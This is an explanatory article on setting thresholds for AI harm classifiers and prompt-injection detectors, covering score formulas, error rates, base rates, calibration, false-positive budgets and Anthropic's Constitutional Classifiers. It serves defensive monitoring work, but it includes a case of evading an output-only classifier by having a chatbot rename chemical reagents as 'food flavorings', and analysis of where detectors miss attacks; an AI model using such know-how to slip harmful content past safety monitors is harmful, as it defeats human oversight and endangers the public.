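# Choosing and calibrating decision thresholds for harm classifiers

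## How a score becomes a decision, and how its errors are measured

A harm classifier is a model that reads messages sent to or from an AI system and scores each one for harmful content, usually between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and software flags every message whose score reaches it. A flag can block the message, cut off a reply, or pass the conversation to a human reviewer or to a slower and more accurate classifier. Harmful and benign messages overlap in their scores, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Lowering the threshold misses fewer harmful messages but flags more benign ones.

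Developers commonly publish results at a threshold of 0.5. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, used it for IBM's open family of classifiers, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses it as a representative value for every dataset and model it compares. That suits a comparison between models. For a live product, Padhi and colleagues leave the threshold to whoever deploys the classifier. A good choice depends on things a benchmark does not contain, above all how much of the traffic is harmful.

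### What the classifier reads

A classifier may score the user's prompt, the system's response, or both together. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) treated classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate tasks for Meta's classifier, reasoning that users mostly ask for things and assistants mostly supply them. One model performs both tasks, with different wording in its instructions for each. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The question is harmless, but a reply that recommends stealing one from a zoo falls under criminal planning.

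A response can be hard to judge without its prompt. *ShieldGemma* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2024) therefore includes the user's message as context when the model scores a response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier at Anthropic that scores the prompt first and then keeps scoring the response, in batches of tokens, as the chatbot writes it. Anthropic built it because attackers had got past a classifier that saw only outputs by telling the chatbot to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless without the question. With both systems set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, paid testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. *TRACE*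 (2026) also scores the reasoning trace that some models write before they answer.

Every error rate below depends on its unit, so a false-positive rate per prompt measures something different from one per exchange. An exchange classifier checks a reply many times as it grows, and a single score over the threshold stops the reply, so a long harmless answer gives the classifier many chances to be wrong. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens in one of their classifiers.

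### Where a guard model's score comes from

Many current harm classifiers are guard models, which is to say language models that developers have trained to give a one-word verdict. The guard model receives a safety policy and the text to judge, and answers with a label word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model emits a token (a word or piece of a word) it assigns a number, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The score uses only the logits of the label words. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the general formula, and for two labels it reads

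$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

where $z$ is the logit of each label word. Only the difference between the two logits counts. Equal logits give 0.5, a lead of 2 for "unsafe" gives 0.88, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. The division throws away whatever probability the model gave to other tokens. If "unsafe" has a probability of 3% and "safe" 1%, with the remaining 96% on words that are no answer at all, the score is still 0.75.

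Developers vary the recipe. *TWGuard* (2026) takes the probability $p$ of the label the model actually emits and uses $p$ if the label is "unsafe" and $1-p$ if it is "safe", which matches the formula only when the two labels hold nearly all the probability. Padhi and colleagues look through the 20 most probable tokens, add up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" (the harmful label in their case) and all variants of "No", and then normalise the two sums. *ShieldGemma* puts two adjustable constants into the formula, a temperature $T$ and an offset $\alpha$:

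$$s = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

where $LL$ is the log-likelihood of the token. Raising either constant pulls scores toward 0.5. The published results use $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, which brings back the plain formula. The same model can thus give the same text different scores under different recipes, and a threshold tuned on one of them means little on another.

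A policy usually has several harm categories. When a model scores each one separately, Inan and colleagues and *ShieldGemma* both use the highest category score as the overall score. Hosted services differ in how detailed their scores are. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, its interface returns thirteen category scores between 0 and 1, along with yes-or-no flags set by OpenAI. In the guide's example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), other services return only levels such as low, medium and high, or integers from 0 to 7, so the operator has only a handful of possible thresholds.

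Some harm classifiers are linear probes rather than guard models. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the chatbot's own internal activations and uses a logistic function to convert it to a score between 0 and 1. It needs the least compute of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues use. The rest of the arithmetic is the same whatever produced the score.

### The threshold and the four outcomes

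Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the decision rule: flag item $x$ if its score $f(x)$ is at least the threshold $\theta$. An operator can also use more than one threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety filter for Bangla, refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it to review when a separate measure of uncertainty reaches 0.45, and allows it otherwise. A second profile lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts.

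With a single threshold, each item ends in one of four boxes.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Benign item | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts. In the formulas $n$ is the number of all items.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR), recall, detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | share of harmful items that the classifier flags |
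| False-negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | share of harmful items that it misses, equal to 1 − TPR |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | share of benign items that it flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged items that really are harmful |
| Base rate, $\pi$ | (TP + FN) / $n$ | share of traffic that is harmful |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / $n$ | share of all traffic that it flags |
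| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |

The pair of TPR and FPR that a given threshold produces is its operating point.

These quantities differ in how easily an operator can measure them. The flag rate comes directly from the logs, while precision requires people to review a sample of the flagged items. The TPR is the hardest to measure because someone has to find the harmful items the classifier missed among everything it let through. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% on a month of production traffic, which includes both correct and incorrect flags. When harmful traffic is rare, the FPR can be at most about as high as the flag rate, since false flags cannot outnumber all flags.

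### Two curves from one set of scores

Each threshold gives one operating point, and moving the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom gives all of them. For example, an invented test set has four harmful items, which score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.35, and four benign items, which score 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
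|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 80% |
| 0.00 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR. It runs from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the opposite corner where it flags everything. Neither rate falls as the threshold drops, because a lower threshold can only add flags. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Precision can rise or fall as the threshold drops. In the table, it falls to 67% when the benign item at 0.70 is flagged, then rises again. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) cites a result by Davis and Goadrich that the two curves for a given classifier and test set contain the same points, except where precision and recall are zero, and that if one classifier's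 ROC curve dominates another's, its precision-recall curve does too.

Each curve can be summarized by the area under it. The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the example, 14 of the 16 possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.875. A classifier that scored at random would get about 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. One common way to compute it is to lower the threshold, record the precision each time another harmful item is flagged, and average the results. In the example, those precisions are 100%, 100%, 75% and 80%, so the AUPRC is about 0.89.

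Guard-model papers often report AUPRC or AUROC because neither requires choosing a threshold; *TWGuard* and *SEA-SafeguardBench* both adopt AUPRC for this reason. But an operator runs a single threshold, and these metrics average over many that no operator would use. AUROC is a particularly weak guide to performance at the very low false-positive rates that products need. F1 describes performance at a single threshold, so its meaning depends on which threshold is used. *Safety Reconstructed* reports F1 at 0.5, whereas *ShieldGemma* reports "optimal F1", the highest value that any threshold reaches on the test data. An operator without labels for live traffic cannot count on achieving that value.

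### One million exchanges a day

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. The operator is considering two thresholds for the same classifier.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.1% | 1% |
| TPR | 80% | 95% |
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 20 | 5 |
| Benign exchanges flagged | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
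| Flag rate | 0.11% | 1.01% |
| Precision on this traffic | about 7% | about 1% |
| Precision on a test set that is half harmful | 99.9% | 99.0% |

One in every 13 or 14 flagged exchanges is harmful at the strict threshold, compared with about one in 106 at the loose one. Moving from strict to loose catches 15 more harmful exchanges a day but wrongly flags about 9,000 more benign ones, or 600 for each extra catch. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false flag, which error rates don't measure.

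The last row of the table is the trap. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign items the loose threshold flags 950 of the former and 10 of the latter, and a developer can truthfully publish a precision of 99%. The classifier, the threshold and both error rates are the same as in the row above, where precision is 1%. Only the mixture has changed. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, and Abbasi and colleagues give the relation in equivalent forms:

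$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The odds that a flagged item is harmful equal TPR/FPR times $\pi/(1-\pi)$, the odds that any given item is harmful. Here the odds before any flag are 1 to 9,999, and TPR/FPR is 800 at the strict threshold and 95 at the loose one. For half of all flags to be correct, TPR/FPR would have to be about 10,000, which at a TPR of 80% requires an FPR of 0.008%.

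The formula also shows why the precision-recall curve changes with the base rate while the ROC curve does not. TPR is calculated only from harmful items and FPR only from benign ones. If a test set has ten times as many benign items of the same kind, false positives and true negatives both increase tenfold, so the FPR and the ROC curve stay the same. Precision falls because it is the number of true positives divided by all flagged items, including benign ones. Williams tested the formula on simulated data. He computed a precision-recall curve on a balanced test set, used the formula to predict the curve for a set with ten times as many negatives as positives, and found good agreement with the measured curve. An operator can use the same formula to estimate precision from a published TPR and FPR at any plausible base rate.

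Plausible base rates vary a good deal. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8% as the share of malicious queries in real deployments and reports precision at that rate. At 8%, the loose threshold above would have a precision of 89%, which nearly eliminates the problem of low precision. A classifier for one narrow and severe kind of harm presumably faces a rate much closer to 0.01%, and the operator may not know that rate to within a factor of ten.

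Abbasi and colleagues measured how precision falls as attacks become rarer, using detectors that check the records of AI agents for signs that an attacker has hijacked the agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879 and, at its chosen threshold, a TPR of 77% and an FPR of 19%. On its own test set, where about half the records were attacks, those rates work out to a precision of roughly 80%. Precision was 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one, and 0.4% at an attack rate of 0.1%. They also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

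AUPRC also depends on the base rate. A random scorer has an AUPRC close to the base rate, and in the same experiments its AUPRC was 0.102 when 10% of runs were attacks and 0.022 when 2% were. The AUPRC of the detector with the AUROC of 0.879 fell from 0.523 to 0.232 over the same change. An AUPRC of 0.5 may be excellent or worthless depending on the test set, so comparing AUPRC values across benchmarks with different shares of harmful items is of little use.

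The ROC curve stays the same when the base rate changes only if the kinds of items within each class stay the same. A change in what benign users are doing can change the FPR. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign runs but 39% of the benchmark's "hard negatives", which are harder to tell from attacks. With the attack rate fixed at 2%, replacing ordinary benign runs with hard negatives lowered precision from 11.7% to 3.9%.

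### Two meanings of "calibrate"

The literature uses "calibrate" for two unrelated operations. One is setting the threshold, which is done on a tuning set. When Cunningham and colleagues write that they calibrated their classifiers to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, they mean that they moved the threshold until it flagged that share of the conversations. The "calibration pool" in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) is a tuning set of 10,000 benign prompts, and each monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% of them. OpenAI warns that policies built on its category scores may need "recalibration" as it upgrades the underlying model, which for most users would mean choosing new thresholds.

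Liu and colleagues mean something else. For them a guard model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that among all verdicts given with 90% confidence, 90% are right. Applied to the harm score itself, this asks that of all items scored 0.9, nine in ten be harmful. Adjusting scores to make that true is score calibration. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of items:

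$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of items in bin $m$ of $M$, and $N$ is the total number of items. A bin where average confidence is 95% and accuracy is 80% has a gap of 15 percentage points.

Choosing a threshold and calibrating scores can each succeed without the other. A threshold can flag exactly 0.1% of benign traffic even if the scores are meaningless as probabilities, because only the order of the scores matters. Any calibration that preserves this order changes the score threshold at each operating point but leaves the ROC curve, and therefore the set of available operating points, unchanged.

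### Three ways to choose, and what each must know

To limit harm to innocent users, an operator can set a false-positive budget, which is the highest acceptable FPR, and then choose the lowest threshold that stays within it. This requires a representative sample of the service's benign traffic. The sample must be large because, at a budget of 0.1%, even 10,000 items would include only ten above the threshold. The method requires no harmful examples, but it doesn't measure how much harm the classifier will catch.

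Another way is to assign a loss to each kind of error and flag an item when the expected loss from letting it through exceeds that from stopping it. The operator needs to know how much worse a miss is than a false flag, and needs scores that are accurate probabilities at the base rate of the live traffic. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes that the ROC curve helps locate the best operating point for given losses, but that no operating point is ideal at every base rate.

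The remaining way to set a threshold is to start from a required detection rate. Abbasi and colleagues put their main threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores of attacks in the training data, so that it flags 80% of them. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of a two-stage system to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming, in which a developer stages attacks to test its own defences. That first stage sent about 10% of all traffic to the second, which was tolerable because a flag there leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. This method needs a set of harmful examples that resembles what attackers will send, which is hard to get. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, with a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, caught 68% of those in the test data, which came from the same benchmark as the training data.

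## Setting the threshold by a false-positive budget

An operator with a false-positive budget fixes the false-positive rate and accepts whatever detection rate the classifier reaches at that setting. Anthropic has set thresholds this way for classifiers that guard its Claude models. Some of the fullest arguments for the method come from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page for an AI system to follow. Prompt-injection detectors score text and flag it above a threshold, as harm classifiers do, although they look for something other than harmful content.

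### The case for starting from benign traffic

Benign messages vastly outnumber harmful ones, so on the service with one million exchanges a day, even an FPR of 0.1% meant ten false flags for every harmful exchange. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) reject the usual rule of picking whichever label has the higher probability, because it treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. In their tests, Meta's PromptGuard detector caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of benign inputs at its default threshold of 0.5. They doubted that any provider would want to block 3% of harmless use.

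Operators can also measure false flags, because benign traffic is plentiful. When harmful messages are rare, a random sample of all traffic is nearly all benign, so the operator can use it to set the threshold. Suppose the base rate is 0.01% and the operator sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of all traffic. Harmful messages can then make up at most a tenth of the flags, and including them makes the threshold only slightly stricter than necessary. This method fails once the base rate exceeds the false-positive budget. If 8% of traffic were harmful, a threshold that flagged 0.1% of all traffic might flag almost only harmful messages and still miss nearly all of them. The operator would then have to remove the harmful messages from the sample before setting the threshold.

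Attacks are much harder to sample than harmless messages, because the ones that matter haven't been invented yet. An attacker can reword a request until the classifier misses it, but cannot change how the classifier scores other people's harmless messages. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) offers some evidence that false-positive rates are steadier than detection rates. Liu tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the outputs of tools that AI agents call, such as a calendar search or a product catalogue, using two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Detectors with high false-positive rates on one benchmark tended to have them on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). The correlation for detection rates was 0.28, and it was 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA, a benchmark of injected emails, tables and code. However, the detectors'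 order by false-positive rate was more consistent than the rates themselves. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 30% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 67% on τ-bench, so an operator still needs a sample of the service's own traffic.

With a false-positive budget, the operator also doesn't have to quantify the harm of a missed attack. Cost-based methods require that estimate, as *Imbalanced classification* (2020) notes in a review of ways to handle rare classes.

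### The Neyman-Pearson lemma and the quantile rule

The theory behind the budget is a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose someone knew how common every possible message $x$ was among harmful messages and among benign ones. Of all the rules that flag at most a share $\alpha$ of benign messages, the rule that catches the most harmful ones looks at the likelihood ratio

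$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{harmful})}{p(x \mid \text{benign})}$$

and flags every message whose ratio exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff sits where the rule uses up the whole budget.

The lemma works like shopping with a fixed sum. Flagging a certain kind of message costs the share of benign traffic it makes up and buys the share of harmful traffic it makes up, so the best plan is to buy the best value first. Take an invented case with a budget of 0.1%:

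| Kind of message | Share of harmful messages | Share of benign messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.05% | 600 |
| B | 20% | 0.05% | 400 |
| C | 40% | 1% | 40 |

Flagging A and B uses the whole false-positive budget and catches 50% of harmful messages. C contains more harmful messages than either, but flagging all of it would produce ten times as many false positives as the budget allows.

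Nobody knows these distributions for real text, so we use the classifier's score in place of the ratio. If the score always rises when the ratio rises, a threshold on the score flags the same messages as a cutoff on the ratio. A classifier that ranks messages in the wrong order can still stay within the budget, but it will catch fewer attacks than the best rule. Because $p(x \mid \text{harmful})$ describes the current mixture of attacks, the best order changes when attackers change their methods, but the limit on false positives does not depend on that mixture.

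In practice the rule is to set the threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the scores on benign data:

$$\theta = q_{1-\alpha}\bigl(f(x) : x \text{ benign}\bigr)$$

An operator with 10,000 benign messages and a false-positive budget of 0.1% scores them all, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold just above the eleventh highest, so that the software flags ten. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) describes this as the classical estimate and proposes a modified version, because the true FPR can exceed the budget if the sample is unlucky. An exchange classifier scores each reply many times, so the operator sorts the highest score from each conversation.

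The resulting threshold can be very close to the top of the scale. When Jacob and colleagues raised PromptGuard's threshold from 0.5 to 0.999, its FPR fell only from 2.9% to 1.8%. Lowering the FPR to 1.03% required a threshold of 0.99988, at which the detector caught 12.8% of attacks. Software that rounds scores to three decimals could not apply that threshold. Another detector, ProtectAI v1, had no usable threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, presumably because too many benign messages scored at the very top of the scale.

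The threshold should be set on one benign sample and tested on a separate one. Jacob and colleagues used their test data for both purposes, and they advise others to set the threshold on a validation set instead. Liu also used test data for both and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

### Why researchers report detection at a low false-positive rate

AUROC is a weak guide when the false-positive budget is tight. False-positive rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the total area.

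Three invented detectors show how much the TPR can differ when the AUROC is the same. For each of them, benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful scores are also normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right), \qquad \text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\theta}{\sigma}\right)$$

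An AUROC of 0.95 requires $\mu = 1.645\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. For an FPR of 1%, the quantile rule puts the threshold at 2.326 for every detector, because the benign scores are the same.

| $\sigma$ of harmful scores | $\mu$ of harmful scores | AUROC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.95 | 0.6% | 16.5% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.95 | 22.2% | 50.0% | 93.1% |
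| 2 | 3.68 | 0.95 | 61.6% | 75.0% | 92.2% |

With $\sigma = 0.5$ the harmful scores cluster around 1.84, which is above nearly all benign scores but below the threshold of 2.326, so the detector misses five in six harmful items. With $\sigma = 2$ some harmful items score so low that no sensible threshold would catch them, but most score well above 2.326. At an FPR of 20% the detectors' ranking reverses. All three have the same AUROC because their differences at low false-positive rates are offset by opposite differences at rates too high for any product to tolerate.

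Partial AUROC keeps only the part of the area that matters. It is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 up to a cap $\alpha$, and dividing it by $\alpha$ gives the average TPR over that band:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \text{TPR}(u)\,du$$

With a cap of 1%, the averages for the three detectors are about 7%, 38% and 69%. The average depends less on a single point of the curve than the TPR at exactly 1% does. But it also gives weight to budgets much tighter than the operator's own, so an operator with a fixed budget will usually prefer the TPR at that budget.

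The argument for looking at low false-positive rates also appears in security and privacy research. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) applies it to attacks that guess whether a given record was in a model's training data, and credits earlier work in computer security with the same practice. In the paper's hypothetical example, Attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only Attack A endangers anybody's privacy, and its AUROC is only about 0.51. The paper also reports a simple real attack that was right 60% of the time on a balanced set of records but identified no training records at an FPR of 0.1%.

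Liu cites membership inference as a precedent for reporting TPR at an FPR of 1%, but the comparison is only partly apt. A privacy attack succeeds if it identifies even a few members of the training set with certainty, whereas a harm classifier that caught 0.1% of attacks with certainty and missed the rest would fail. Both fields have reason to ignore a detector's performance at an FPR of 50%, but a defender also needs a high TPR at the low FPR.

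Jacob and colleagues show how misleading AUROC can be for real detectors. They compared existing detectors with their own, PromptShield, which they trained on several base models.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| PromptShield on Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.960 | 67.3% | 30.8% |
| PromptShield on DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
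| PromptShield on Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

InjecGuard has a much lower AUROC than PromptGuard but catches more attacks at an FPR of 1%. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better across the low-FPR range, but in their own figures PromptGuard is ahead at 0.1% and behind again at 0.05%. Similarly, the small Llama model beats DeBERTa by 24 points at an FPR of 1% but trails it slightly at 0.1%. An operator therefore needs the TPR at their own FPR budget, not just at "a low FPR".

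The true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR) is noisy because it depends on the few benign items that score highest. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), one detector had an AUROC of 0.986 with a standard deviation of 0.006 over three repeats, but its TPR at an FPR of 1% was 74% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

### Constitutional Classifiers

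The best-documented use of a false-positive budget on a commercial chatbot comes from Anthropic. Its Constitutional Classifiers mainly detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first generation cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase, equal to 19 conversations, was not statistically significant.

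In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described four systems, the first of which was their own version of that older design. That pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier that replaced it each had a false-positive budget of 0.1% of WildChat. The next system was a two-stage cascade, and they set its second classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when running alone. The cascade refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it, so it should refuse at most 0.1%.

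Cunningham and colleagues did not apply the budget to the first stage, because a flag there does not by itself cause a refusal. They set that stage's threshold using red-team data. In the final system, a linear probe screens traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it, roughly half as much as the cascade's first stage. The score for those exchanges combines the probe's logit, weighted 0.55, with the second classifier's, weighted 0.45. They do not state how they chose the final system's thresholds, though in their earlier experiments with probes they used the same budget of 0.1% of WildChat.

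| System | Threshold rule | Refusals in production | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | second stage: 0.1% of WildChat; first stage: red-team data | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
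| Final system with probe | not stated | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

All four systems refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, though that traffic evidently differs from WildChat. The 0.1% was the budget for three of the systems; for the final system, it is the figure used elsewhere in the work. The final system's rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which the classifier scored live traffic but did not act on its verdicts. An appendix instead attributes the production rates to the first week after deployment, so the four figures may not cover comparable periods.

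Most of the systems have the same refusal rate on WildChat, so the last column roughly compares their robustness at an equal burden on users. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. At the cascade's rate, testers would have expected between one and two vulnerabilities in the final system's 198,000 queries, and they found one. There is stronger evidence that scoring the whole exchange helps. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older design's rate. However, Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems, so the systems were not all tested under the same conditions.

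Two published abstracts of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues give different refusal rates. The abstract on the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations web page gives 0.036%, with a 5.4-fold reduction in computation and more than 560,000 red-team queries. Those figures are for the two-stage cascade, and the abstract may date from an earlier version of the paper. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 0.05% and a 40-fold reduction, which are the figures for the final system and match the January version.

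Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. In the paper, however, the 0.05% is a flag rate, which is only an upper limit on the FPR. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, in a sample too small to measure it well. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that.

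### What a budget leaves undecided

A false-positive budget limits the harm to innocent users but not the number of attacks that get through. In Liu's tests on AgentDojo, with every detector held to an FPR of 1%, the TPR ranged from 0.5% to 82%. Flagging 1% of messages at random would catch 1% of attacks, so the worst detector did worse than chance while staying within its budget. PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA but 2% of those in AgentDojo at the same FPR. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. Jacob and colleagues measured a TPR of 12.8% for PromptGuard at an FPR of about 1%, whereas Meta had reported 71% on its own data.

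The lemma offers a partial answer because it concerns the highest TPR achievable within the budget. After fixing the FPR, the operator compares classifiers at that FPR and uses the one with the highest TPR. This comparison still requires attack data, which is hard to get, but bad attack data can lead only to a poor choice of classifier, not to too many false flags. If even the best classifier catches too little, the operator can look for a better one or make the consequences of a flag less severe, as Anthropic did in the first stage of its cascade.

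The choice between 0.1% and 1% also needs a reason. Jacob and colleagues report results for four budgets from 1% down to 0.05% without recommending one, and Cunningham and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.1%. An operator can at least estimate the effects of each rate. Someone who sends 20 messages a day would be wrongly refused about once every 50 days at 0.1% and once every five days at 1%. If human reviewers can each check 200 flags a day, one million daily exchanges would require about five reviewers at 0.1% and fifty at 1%.

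For AI agents, a false-positive budget is more naturally set per task, because a single false flag can stop the whole job. In Liu's tests on AgentDojo, the detector Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of harmless tool outputs, which would have blocked 3.1% of tasks. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which presents open-source guardrails for agents, sets its budget at the task level and compares detectors at thresholds that each reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%.

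False positives can also fall unevenly across users, which an average rate doesn't show. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did, even though each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat. A chemistry student may run into refusals far more often than once in 50 days, while most users never see one.

Any false-positive budget implies how many extra false flags the operator will accept to catch one more attack. On the service with 100 harmful exchanges among a million, raising the FPR from 0.1% to 1% adds about 9,000 false flags a day. If the detectors performed there as they did for Jacob and colleagues, PromptShield on the 8B Llama model would catch about 29 more attacks, at 305 extra false flags each. The DeBERTa version would catch 12 more, at 765 each, and PromptGuard about three more, at roughly 2,700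 each. An operator who moves all three detectors from 0.1% to 1% therefore accepts almost nine times as many false flags per additional attack from PromptGuard as from the Llama version of PromptShield, without having decided how many false flags catching an attack is worth.

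## Setting the threshold from calibrated probabilities and costs

A team can set a false-positive budget without stating how bad a miss is. The cost-based method requires them to assign a cost to a miss first. If the classifier's score is a true probability of harm, they can then calculate the threshold directly.

### The expected-cost rule

The idea predates harm classifiers. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces one version to Pauker and Kassirer's work on medical decisions. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a standard machine learning version, which is to take whichever action has the lower expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent.

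Let $p$ be the probability that a message is harmful, $C_{FN}$ the cost of letting a harmful message through and $C_{FP}$ the cost of flagging a benign one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the message then costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, and letting it through costs $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

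If a miss is as bad as 99 false flags, then $C_{FP}=1$, $C_{FN}=99$ and the threshold is $1/(1+99) = 0.01$. The operator should flag a message that has a 98% chance of being harmless, because its 2% chance of being harmful is above the threshold.

The costs need not be in money, and only their ratio matters here. Elkan shows that multiplying every cost by the same number, or adding the same amount to every cost, leaves all the decisions as they were. When correct decisions also have costs, the threshold becomes

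$$\frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN})+(C_{FN}-C_{TP})}$$

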